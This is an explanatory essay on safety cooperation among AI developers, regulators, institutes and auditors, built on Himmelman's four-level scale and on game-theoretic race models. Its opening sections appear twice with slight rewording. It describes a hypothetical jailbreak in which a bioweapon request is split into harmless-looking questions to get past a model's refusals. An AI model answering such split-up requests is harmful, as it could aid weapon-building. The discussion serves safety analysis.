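# How AI developers, regulators and auditors work together on safety

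## The parties and the four levels of working together

A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and compete to sell them. They share many safety problems. A trick that gets one company's chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may well work on a rival's. Governments want to know what a new model can do before its release, and customers and insurers want someone other than the seller to check the seller's claims. So developers have begun to exchange warnings about flaws, test each other's models, give government scientists access to models before release, and open some of their records to outsiders. People call all this "cooperation" or "collaboration", although running a joint testing team takes much more commitment from two organisations than exchanging an email about a bug.

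### What each party holds

A developer, or lab, is a company that trains and releases AI models. Most of the safety work between organisations concerns the few developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. It also counts a company as a developer if it greatly extends the abilities of someone else's model, for instance by further training, but not if it only builds products on the model.

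Developers hold the models, so they can run a version with the safety filters off, look inside it, read the training records and ask the people who built it. But they are short of credibility because the company vouching for a product also wants to launch it. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders may be free of this conflict of interest but often cannot see enough to judge the risk.

A regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, is a public body with legal power to demand information, restrict products or impose penalties. No other party can force a developer to hand over a document. But regulators know less about the models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors partly because governments alone may lack the technical expertise or speed.

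Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks but usually have no power to compel anyone. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and by October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an institute or something close to one. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU AI Office both regulates the whole European AI market and evaluates models much as an institute does.

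A government institute can contribute secret information. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that testing whether a model would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon involves sensitive national-security information. A company can hire biologists, but it usually cannot learn what an intelligence service knows about who is trying to build which weapons, whereas a government body at least might.

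Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test a model or examine an incident. Two examples are METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Evaluators have expertise in testing, and those that work with several developers can see across companies in a way that no single developer can. An auditor checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The two jobs overlap, and one organisation may do both. But an evaluator can simply report how many hacking tasks a model completed, while an auditor must also determine whether the company did what it had promised to do about such a result.

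Both kinds of outsider depend on the developer for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers mostly grant it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues want much more auditing, and several of them have a stake in it because they work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their description of how access works today does not depend on that stake.

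### Himmelman's four levels

The best scale for sorting these relations comes from community health work in the United States. Arthur Himmelman, a consultant in Minneapolis who advised coalitions of public agencies, charities and neighbourhood groups, found people using "networking", "coordinating", "cooperating" and "collaborating" in confusing ways. *Collaboration for a Change* (Himmelman, 2004) defines the four words as levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it and adds one new element.

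| | Networking | Coordinating | Cooperating | Collaborating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties do | Exchange information for mutual benefit | Also alter their activities to achieve a common purpose | Also share resources | Also enhance one another's capacity |
| Relationship | Informal | Formal | Formal | Formal |
| Time | Minimal | Moderate | Substantial | Extensive |
| Trust | Limited | Moderate | High | Very high |
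| Turf | No need to share it | No need to share it | Significant access to each other's | Extensive areas in common |
| Resources | No sharing needed | Little or no sharing | Moderate to extensive sharing, with some sharing of risks, responsibilities and rewards | Full sharing, including risks, responsibilities and rewards |

"Turf" is an organisation's control over its own staff, premises, clients, methods and decisions. Himmelman names time, trust and turf as the three most common barriers to working together, so the table also shows what each level requires of the parties. His example is a public health department and a neighbourhood health centre that both look after small children. They network when they tell each other what services they offer. They coordinate when they change their opening hours so that parents can use both, and cooperate when they share the staff and money they use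 to reach families. They collaborate when they also train each other's staff.

Some of Himmelman's terms are looser than they look in the table. He calls coordinating "formal" but doesn't mention written agreements until he describes cooperating, and then only "in some cases". By "formal" he seems to mean that the parties have settled an arrangement, whether or not they have signed it. He also defines resources broadly, to include money, staff, knowledge, property and access to people. In AI safety work, the most important resources are staff, money, computing power and access to models.

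Of the four levels, collaborating is the one people most often claim to have reached when they haven't. It requires capacity building, which means giving another organisation skills, tools, people or funds that it keeps and can use by itself. A developer that lends an institute two engineers for a month shares a resource, and it also builds capacity if the institute's own staff can do the engineers' job after they leave.

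Mashek's *Understanding the Collaboration Continuum* (2015) added an end point on each side of the four levels. At the near end is "immuring", her word for working alone, with no input from other organisations. At the far end is "integrating", a complete merger of operations, administration and budgets, after which nobody can tell the original organisations apart. Strictly speaking, neither is a way of working together, since only one organisation acts in each case. Mashek concedes this in her later guide, *The Collaboration Continuum*, but keeps both as a reminder that working alone is always an option.

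Mashek insists that no level is inherently better than another, and Himmelman wrote the same below his own table. This is easy to forget because "collaboration" sounds like praise. She adds that partnerships often struggle because the partners attempt a higher level than they have the means for. Networking needs little more than a communication channel and someone to respond. Cooperating needs written agreements and a settled way to make decisions about shared resources. Her explanation is a practitioner's judgement, not a measured result, but it is a reason to ask what staff and procedures support any announced partnership.

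Himmelman and Mashek differ on one cell of the table. Himmelman says coordinating requires no sharing of turf, while Mashek says it requires "some". Mashek's version looks more accurate for AI companies, because a developer that changes its release checklist at a rival's request gives up a little control over its own product.

### One flaw at every level

Suppose developer A finds that its model refuses to help with a biological weapon when a user asks outright, but helps when the user spreads the request over a dozen harmless-looking questions. A's engineers suspect that rival developer B's model has the same weakness, because both companies train their models to refuse in much the same way.

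A could fix its own model and tell nobody. This is immuring, and it leaves B's model vulnerable to anyone else who finds the same trick.

If A's head of security writes to her counterpart at B and describes the trick, the two companies are networking. Writing the message takes her an afternoon, and B doesn't commit to acting on it. A only has to trust B not to leak the message or use it in advertising. Most of what people call information sharing is networking in this sense, a voluntary exchange of safety knowledge that usually happens before any particular harm or apart from it.

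The two companies coordinate once both change what they do. Each adds split-up requests to the tests it runs before every release, and they agree that neither will publish the trick until both have a fix. Someone at each company now needs the authority to change a release checklist, and the companies share a purpose on which either can let the other down. But each still tests only its own model.

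Suppose next that B lends A two biologists who can tell a dangerous answer from one that is only alarming, and that A lets B's testers work on a version of its model without the filters. The two companies are now cooperating. They need lawyers to draw up a contract on what the testers may copy and whom they may tell, because B's staff will learn things about A's model that a competitor would want to know.

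Collaborating would go further. A, which has the better testers, would spend two months teaching B's team and give B the software that generates the split-up requests. B could then find the next flaw of this type without A's help. For the exchange to be mutual in Himmelman's sense, B would have to do something comparable for A, perhaps in biology. A would also have made a competitor stronger, which no health department has to worry about when it trains a clinic's staff. If the two then put their testing teams into one body with one budget, they would have integrated that part of their work.

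How closely the parties should work together depends on how hard the flaw is to fix. If the repair takes a day, the email is enough, and a joint programme would waste good testers' time. But if nobody yet knows how to fix the flaw, B learns from the email only that it has a problem.

### Rival definitions and a test of the scale

Himmelman's usage is far from standard, even among people who write about AI safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal analysis of work between developers, would be a natural place to look for a strict sense of "collaboration".

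## The parties and the four levels of working together

A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and compete to sell them. They share many safety problems. A trick that gets one company's chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may well work on a rival's. Governments want to know what a new model can do before its release, and customers and insurers want someone other than the seller to check its claims. So developers have begun to exchange warnings about flaws, test each other's models, give government scientists access before release, and open some of their records to outsiders. People call all of this "cooperation" or "collaboration", although emailing about a bug requires much less of two organisations than running a joint testing team.

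### What each party holds

A developer, or lab, is a company that trains and releases AI models. Most safety work between organisations concerns the few developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The paper also counts as a developer a company that greatly extends the abilities of somebody else's model, for instance by further training, but not one that only builds products on it.

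Developers hold the models, so they can run a version with the safety filters off, inspect its internal workings, read the training records and ask the people who built it. But their assurances have limited credibility because they also want to launch the product. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders may be free of this conflict of interest but often cannot see enough to judge the risk.

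A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, restrict products or impose penalties, such as the European Union's AI Office. No other party can force a developer to hand over documents. Regulators know less about the models than developers do, and Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly because governments alone may lack the necessary technical expertise and speed.

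Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks but usually have no power to compel anyone. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and by October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an institute or something close to one. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU AI Office regulates the whole European AI market and also evaluates models much as an institute does.

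A government institute can draw on state secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests of whether a model would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon involve sensitive national-security information. A company can hire biologists, but it usually cannot learn what an intelligence service knows about who is trying to build which weapons. A government institute at least has a chance of learning this.

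Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a developer's models or examine incidents. Examples include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Evaluators have expertise in testing, and those that work with several developers can compare companies in ways no single developer can. An auditor checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The two jobs overlap, and one organisation may do both. But an evaluator can stop after reporting how many hacking tasks a model completed, for example, while an auditor must also check whether the company did what it had promised to do about such a result.

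Evaluators and auditors both depend on the developer for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers mostly grant it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors may publish. Brundage and colleagues want much more auditing than there is now. Several of them work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

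### Himmelman's four levels

A useful scale for sorting these relations comes from community work in the United States. Arthur Himmelman, a consultant who wrote for coalitions of public agencies, charities and neighbourhood groups, found the everyday use of "networking", "coordinating", "cooperating" and "collaborating" confusing. His *Collaboration for a Change* (2004) gives each word a fixed meaning. Each level includes everything in the one before it and adds one new element. Public health bodies adopted the scale, and the Wisconsin Department of Health Services reproduces his table in its *Collaboration Continuum*.

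| | Networking | Coordinating | Cooperating | Collaborating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties do | Exchange information for mutual benefit | Also alter their activities to achieve a common purpose | Also share resources | Also enhance one another's capacity |
| Relationship | Informal | Formal | Formal | Formal |
| Time | Minimal | Moderate | Substantial | Extensive |
| Trust | Limited | Moderate | High | Very high |
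| Turf | No need to share it | No need to share it | Significant access to each other's | Extensive areas in common |
| Resources | No sharing needed | Little or no sharing | Moderate to extensive sharing, with some sharing of risks, responsibilities and rewards | Full sharing, including risks, responsibilities and rewards |

"Turf" is an organisation's control over its own staff, premises, clients, methods and decisions. Himmelman names time, trust and turf as the three most common barriers to working together, so the table also shows what each level requires. His example is a public health department and a neighbourhood health centre that look after small children. They network when they tell each other what they do for those children. They coordinate when they change their schedules so that parents can use both services more easily, and cooperate when they share the resources they use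 to reach families. They collaborate when they also train each other's staff.

The table makes some details look more precise than they are. Himmelman calls coordinating "formal", but he doesn't mention written agreements until he discusses cooperating, and then only "in some cases". He seems to mean by "formal" that the parties have settled an arrangement, which need not be signed. He counts knowledge, property and access to people as resources, as well as money and staff. In AI safety work, the most important resources are staff, money, computing power and access to models.

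Collaborating requires capacity building, which means giving another organisation skills, tools, people or funds that it can keep and use by itself. A developer that lends an institute two engineers for a month has shared a resource. It has also built capacity if the institute's own staff can do the engineers' work after they leave.

Debra Mashek (2015), in *Understanding the Collaboration Continuum*, added an end point on each side of the four levels. The near end is "immuring", which means working alone, with no input from other organisations. The far end is "integrating", a complete merger of operations, administration and budgets, after which nobody can tell the original organisations apart. Neither is strictly a way of working together, since only one organisation is acting in each case. Mashek concedes this in her web guide, *The Collaboration Continuum*, but keeps both as a reminder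 that working alone is an option.

Mashek is firm that no level is inherently better than another, and Himmelman wrote the same under his own table. This is easy to forget because "collaboration" sounds like praise. Mashek adds that partnerships often struggle because the partners attempt a higher level without the means for it. Networking needs little more than a communication channel and someone to respond, whereas cooperating needs written agreements and an established way to make decisions about shared resources. Her explanation is a practitioner's judgement, but it is a reason to ask what staff and procedures support any announced partnership.

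Himmelman and Mashek differ on one cell of the table. Himmelman says coordinating requires no sharing of turf, while Mashek says it requires "some". Mashek's version looks more accurate for AI companies, because a developer that changes its release checklist at a rival's request has already given up a little control over its own product.

### One flaw at every level

Suppose a developer, A, finds that its model refuses to help with a biological weapon when a user asks outright, but helps when the user spreads the request over a dozen harmless-looking questions. A's engineers suspect that the model of a rival, B, has the same weakness, since both companies train their models to refuse in much the same way.

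A could fix its own model and tell nobody, which is immuring. B's model would then remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the trick.

If A's head of security writes to her counterpart at B and describes the trick, the two companies are networking. This takes her an afternoon, and B makes no promises and may not act on the message. A only has to trust B not to leak it or use it in advertising. Most of what people call information sharing is networking of this kind, in which companies voluntarily exchange safety knowledge, usually before any particular harm or separately from it.

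Companies A and B coordinate once both change what they do. Each adds split-up requests to the tests it runs before every release, and they agree that neither will publish the trick until both have a fix. Someone at each company now needs the authority to change a release checklist, and the companies share a purpose on which either could let the other down. But each company still tests only its own model.

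Suppose next that B lends A two biologists, who can tell a dangerous answer from one that is only alarming, and that A lets B's testers work on a version of its model without the filters. The companies are now cooperating, and they need a contract on what the testers may copy and whom they may tell, because B's people will see things about A's model that a competitor would want to know.

Collaborating would go further. A, which has the better testers, would spend two months teaching B's team and hand over the software that generates the split-up requests. B could then find the next flaw of this type without A's help. For the exchange to be mutual, B would have to do something comparable for A, perhaps in biology. A would also have made a competitor stronger, a problem a health department doesn't have when it trains a clinic's staff. If the two companies then combined their testing teams into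 one body with one budget, they would have integrated that part of their work.

The level they should choose depends on how hard the flaw is to repair. If the repair takes a day, the email is enough, and a joint programme would waste good testers' time. But when nobody yet knows how to repair the flaw, B learns from the email that it has a problem and gets no help solving it.

### Other definitions, and a test of the scale

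Himmelman's usage is far from standard in writing about AI safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) uses "collaboration" for a voluntary information-sharing arrangement within the Frontier Model Forum (an industry non-profit), the Forum's fund for independent research, and safety tests that labs run on each other's models. On Himmelman's scale, the information sharing is networking, while the fund and the tests are cooperating because the companies contribute money or access.

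Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" as the umbrella term, though they acknowledge in a footnote that scholars have reached little consensus on these words. It covers coordination, in which parties voice shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue shared goals jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 nations and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI for good. Himmelman would count this as no more than networking if none of the signatories then did anything differently. Bucknall and colleagues' example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British safety institutes. Himmelman would call that cooperating if the institutes pooled staff or access, and collaborating only if the exercise made one of them more capable.

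Management scholars use these terms just as loosely. Xavier Castañer and Nuno Oliveira reviewed nine leading management journals from 1948 to 2017 and found that only 11 per cent of the articles that use "collaboration", "coordination" or "cooperation" define the word. In a Social Science Space interview, *Collaboration, Coordination and Cooperation Between Organizations* (2020), they defined coordination as jointly deciding on common goals and cooperation as carrying those goals out. They defined collaboration as voluntarily helping a partner with either the common goals or the partner's private ones. If A and B count as partners, A's email is collaboration on this definition, whereas Himmelman puts it on his lowest level. It qualifies because A is voluntarily helping B with B's own problem.

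Castañer and Oliveira sort relations by whose goal is at stake and whether the parties are still choosing it or already acting on it. Himmelman sorts them by what the parties contribute. His approach is more practical for judging announcements by companies and governments, because an outsider can often find out whether staff moved or somebody got access to a model, but can seldom find out what the parties' goals were. But Castañer and Oliveira make voluntariness part of a definition, while Himmelman mostly takes it for granted.

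A harder objection is that working relations may not lie along a single line. In *Exploring Conceptualization and Operationalization of Interorganizational Interactions*, a public administration dissertation, Williams (2015) calls the continuum a "widely stated but untested notion" and tests it. He surveyed over 200 working relations between national and international defence organisations, scored them on features such as trust, formality, autonomy and joint decision-making, and used a statistical method called cluster analysis to group similar relations. If the relations lay along one line, they should fall into recognisable steps, with the features rising together.

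About half of the cases Williams studied formed a clear group, marked by formal agreements, joint decision-making and dense communication, which he identifies as collaboration. He could not sort the rest into cooperation and coordination, so the cases did not form neat steps. This is not very surprising, because his scheme had ten features with three possible values each, which makes 59,049 combinations. Within the collaborating group, trust and the partners' autonomy varied widely. Trust was related to how successful participants thought the relationship was, but was a poor guide to which kind of relationship it was.

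His result does not fully refute Himmelman, because the sample came from one sector and the two define the levels differently. He tested three forms, placed cooperation below coordination, and defined collaboration by joint decisions. Himmelman places coordination below cooperation and defines collaboration by capacity building. The finding matters most for the lower rows of Himmelman's table, where trust, time and turf increase with the level. Himmelman's definitions can still describe what organisations do together, but they don't show how far the organisations trust each other. For example, two companies may well share staff under a contract that is tight because neither trusts the other.

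### What a scale for willing partners leaves out

Himmelman wrote for organisations that had chosen to join a coalition. He knew they were rarely equals, and much of his paper is about large institutions that invite a community to take part but keep control of the decisions and the money. He recommends that they share power. A regulator can do this only to a limited extent, because it is no longer regulating a company if it lets that company help decide whether it has broken the rules.

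If B in the example were a regulator and the flaw had already done harm, A's message would be incident reporting, which means telling an authority or an affected party about a specific failure, often under a legal deadline. Information would pass from one organisation to another, as in networking, but A might send it because the law gave it a few days to do so, and the regulator might respond with a fine. If A then changed its tests on the regulator's orders, an observer using Himmelman's table would see altered activities and might write down "coordinating", though the two never agreed on anything. Organisations can still work closely under compulsion, and most of the relations that Williams classed as collaboration were mandatory, but compulsion changes what an exchange of information means to the party that has to send it.

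Full collaborating creates a different problem when B is an auditor. It involves sharing all risks and rewards, and an auditor who shares in the rewards of a launch has a reason to approve it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when people move between auditor and company. They also want auditors to see model internals and governance records and to interview staff. A good audit would then give the auditor deep access to the developer's turf but no share of the rewards, and Himmelman's table has no column for that combination. The extreme case is the embedded evaluator, an outsider whose lasting access to a developer's systems and staff comes close to an employee's. Safety institutes face a milder version. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might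 affect their impartiality.

One party can also provide most of the help. Williams notes that organisations may take part in the same relationship with different degrees of commitment, but he still counts this as collaboration once they have set up a joint structure for making decisions. Pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release, counts as cooperating because the developer shares access and the testers share their time. The developer learns of faults it can still fix, and a government tester learns what is about to reach its citizens.

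Competition law gives rivals a further reason to stop short of the top of the scale. Competing companies that merge their turf may end up dividing customers or holding back products by agreement, which the law exists to prevent. Two clinics that divide a neighbourhood between them raise no such concern. Companies can also hand some of their turf to a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry sets up to write and enforce rules for its own members, with or without government supervision. The members begin as willing partners and then give the body power to penalise them, a change that no level on the scale describes.

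The level alone is not enough to describe the relation between a developer and those who oversee it. It also matters whether either party can compel the other, and whether either must stay independent. For example, a regulator and an institute without legal powers might run the same test on the same model. Only the regulator can fine the developer for what the test finds, and the developer will consider that when deciding how much information to volunteer.

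## Why the parties share or hold back

A developer deciding whether to share its safety work has to guess what the others will do in return. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can describe this problem compactly. Developers A and B have each done safety work that would help the other, and each must decide whether to share it before knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table are invented and represent what each outcome is worth to a company, counting everything it cares about.

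| | B shares | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both companies share, each has a safer model and neither falls behind. A company that shares and receives nothing gets a payoff of 0, because its engineers have used their time to help a competitor. The company that only takes gets 3 because it has the other's work, though it gets no feedback on its own.

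Suppose A believes that B will share with probability p. Sharing is then worth 4p to A on average, and holding back is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Sharing is better for A when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. If A thinks B is only 60 per cent likely to share, A does better to hold back, although both companies would gain if both shared. A's only reason to hold back is doubt that B will share. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

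Suppose the taker's payoff is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the shared work would also improve B's product and win customers from A. Holding back is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from sharing, whatever A believes about B. Even if A is certain that B will share, A gets 5 by holding back and 4 by sharing, so reassurance from B doesn't change A's choice. B reasons in the same way, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 when each could have had 4 if both had shared.

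The same two companies can face a stag hunt over one piece of work and a prisoner's dilemma over another, depending partly on how commercially valuable the work is to the recipient. A warning about a trick for extracting weapons advice has little commercial value, but a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be worth a great deal.

### Five things that make sharing more likely

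Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use the same kind of table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to study whether AI companies will take enough care. In their game, a company "cooperates" by keeping its spending on safety at an acceptable level. Himmelman uses the word differently, but the arithmetic also fits a decision to share. The paper names five factors that favour cooperation: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

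Trust here means p, the probability that the other side will cooperate. A company can raise others' trust by letting them see what it does. Askell and colleagues suggest publishing the reasons for release decisions, inviting outsiders into the lab and paying people to find flaws. They prefer openness that grows in steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating at any one of them.

The other factors are the four payoffs in the table. In the stag hunt, a one-point change in any of them can lower the required probability from 2/3 to 1/2. Shared upside, the value of sharing when the other side shares too, would rise from 4 to 5 if the companies worked on problems whose solutions both could use. Askell and colleagues propose common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety work, and joint research on verifying what a system can do.

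Exposure is low when a company that shares alone loses little, for example when its payoff is 1 instead of 0. Customers who pay more for safe products lower exposure, because they reward the careful company even when its rival shares nothing in return. A company can also limit its exposure by first sharing material that would do it little harm if the rival shared nothing.

Low advantage means that a party gains little by using what others share while sharing nothing itself. Fines, liability for harm and customers who avoid unsafe products all reduce this gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust, exposure and the shared downside cannot make mutual sharing stable, because taking without sharing still earns 5 and mutual sharing earns only 4. A penalty of 2 on the taker cuts its payoff back to 3 and restores the stag hunt. Raising the payoff for mutual sharing enough would also make it stable.

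Shared downside is the harm everyone suffers when nobody cooperates. If both companies come to see their payoff when neither cooperates as 1 rather than 2, because an accident at either would damage both, they have more reason to risk cooperating. Askell and colleagues therefore want to correct the belief that companies can ignore safety and security risks without consequence. Liability and regulation also make it more expensive for both companies to neglect safety.

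Askell and colleagues admit that real companies can cooperate by degrees, neglect safety without meaning to, and fail to notice whether a rival has kept its word. They also think a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is, because developers deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose A and B in the prisoner's dilemma each share until the other fails to, then stop for good. A company that withholds while the other shares gains 1 point once and loses 2 points in every later exchange. It does better to keep sharing if each exchange has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to another. But they note that very fast AI progress would make the situation more like a single round, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

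### A race in which knowledge adds danger

Sharing also affects how fast companies think they must move. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

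Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team makes a small cut to its safety, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

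When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the capability gap between the best team and the next. If the leader sets its safety level at s, the second team has to set its own lower by the size of the gap to catch up. For the second team, winning would then be worth s minus the gap, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. So the leader can hold off its rival only by keeping s at or below the gap divided by e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

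If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, because they suspect they are behind. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for some sample values.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability limit (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
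| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Where two teams with a limit of 2 run any risk, halving the enmity nearly halves the danger, and adding three more teams raises it sharply. Surprisingly, ignorance is the safest state in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". The last row is a partial exception, since when capability matters little and enmity is low, the teams are safer if everyone knows everything than if each knows only its own position.

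Enmity is the factor that people can most easily change. Suggested ways to reduce it include building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. In a 2018 statement quoted by Askell and colleagues, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, also treats enmity as important. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

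### Does the result survive other assumptions?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a similar race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. "Decisiveness" is how strongly better performance raises the chance of winning. Public knowledge leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut back on safety if they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so in most races public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

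Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Frontier AI could fit either description, because a new model usually extends its predecessor but developers can't be sure which training method will matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also recall the race for the atomic bomb, which was driven partly by American uncertainty about German progress. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

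Another assumption is that the teams choose once and cannot make a deal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) whether two competing firms could sustain such a slowdown. In their model, each firm keeps choosing its speed while a safety threshold rises steadily. The leader may advance a certain distance beyond the threshold and then pause until the threshold or its rival catches up. The firms keep to this because each knows a breach would start an all-out race. But a firm can only respond to a breach it can see, and according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make the slowdown harder to sustain. Knowing a rival's progress can therefore help firms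 enforce an agreement, even though it can intensify a race when they have none.

AI companies may also compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as Askell and colleagues point out. They add that late entrants often do well because they can use the leader's research and learn from the market. If coming first matters less than Armstrong and colleagues suppose, companies are less tempted to skimp on safety.

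Finally, people may not calculate as the equations require. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who lagged behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of one such game. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A company that has made unsafe moves may lose everything at the end. Only that company bears the risk, so the game leaves out the shared disaster at the centre of the older models. It still suggests that learning that a rival is ahead can lead people to take more risks.

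### Methods and news of progress

Sharing safety methods affects a race between developers differently from sharing news of progress. If developer A gives developer B a faster way to test for dangerous answers, B can take the same precautions with less delay. If A tells B that its next model writes software twice as well and will launch in March, B learns how far behind it is.

In the race model, halving the amount that safety precautions slow every team has the same effect as doubling μ, because a team that skimps on them then gains half as much speed. For two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. Sharing a safety method can therefore make even a race between hostile teams less dangerous, as long as it doesn't also reveal who is ahead.

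Many findings contain both safety information and information useful to competitors. For example, a test result showing that a model can plan a cyberattack is a safety warning, but it also reveals what the model can do. Safety methods can also speed up development if they make a model more useful. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that cooperation which accelerates development increases the expected damage unless the partners pay a fee that reflects that damage. The paper also notes that before labs can begin work under a direct deal, they have to find a suitable partner, agree on who owns the results, draft a contract without revealing secrets, and set up a way to check that both comply.

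A company or country that is ahead might share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some technical discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The leader has to choose discoveries that are valuable to the rival but don't help it race.

### Free riding and the unknown danger point

With more than two developers, each can hope that somebody else will do the work. Suppose that each of five companies could build a safety test at a cost of 3, and that each test would be worth 1 to every company. If all five build one, each company spends 3 and gets back 5. But a company gets back only 1 from its own test, so it would rather skip building one and use the others' tests. If all of them reason this way, nobody builds any.

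A public good is something people can benefit from without paying for it, which economists call free riding. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this idea to preparations for AI accidents, such as agreed emergency procedures. These preparations benefit society broadly, but the companies that slow down or keep staff on standby bear the costs.

A known danger point can remove the temptation to free ride. If everyone knows that a disaster will happen unless the group contributes a certain amount, and the group is about to contribute exactly that, nobody gains by withdrawing. Researchers study this with threshold public-goods games. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* notes that such games have several stable outcomes, including one in which nobody contributes.

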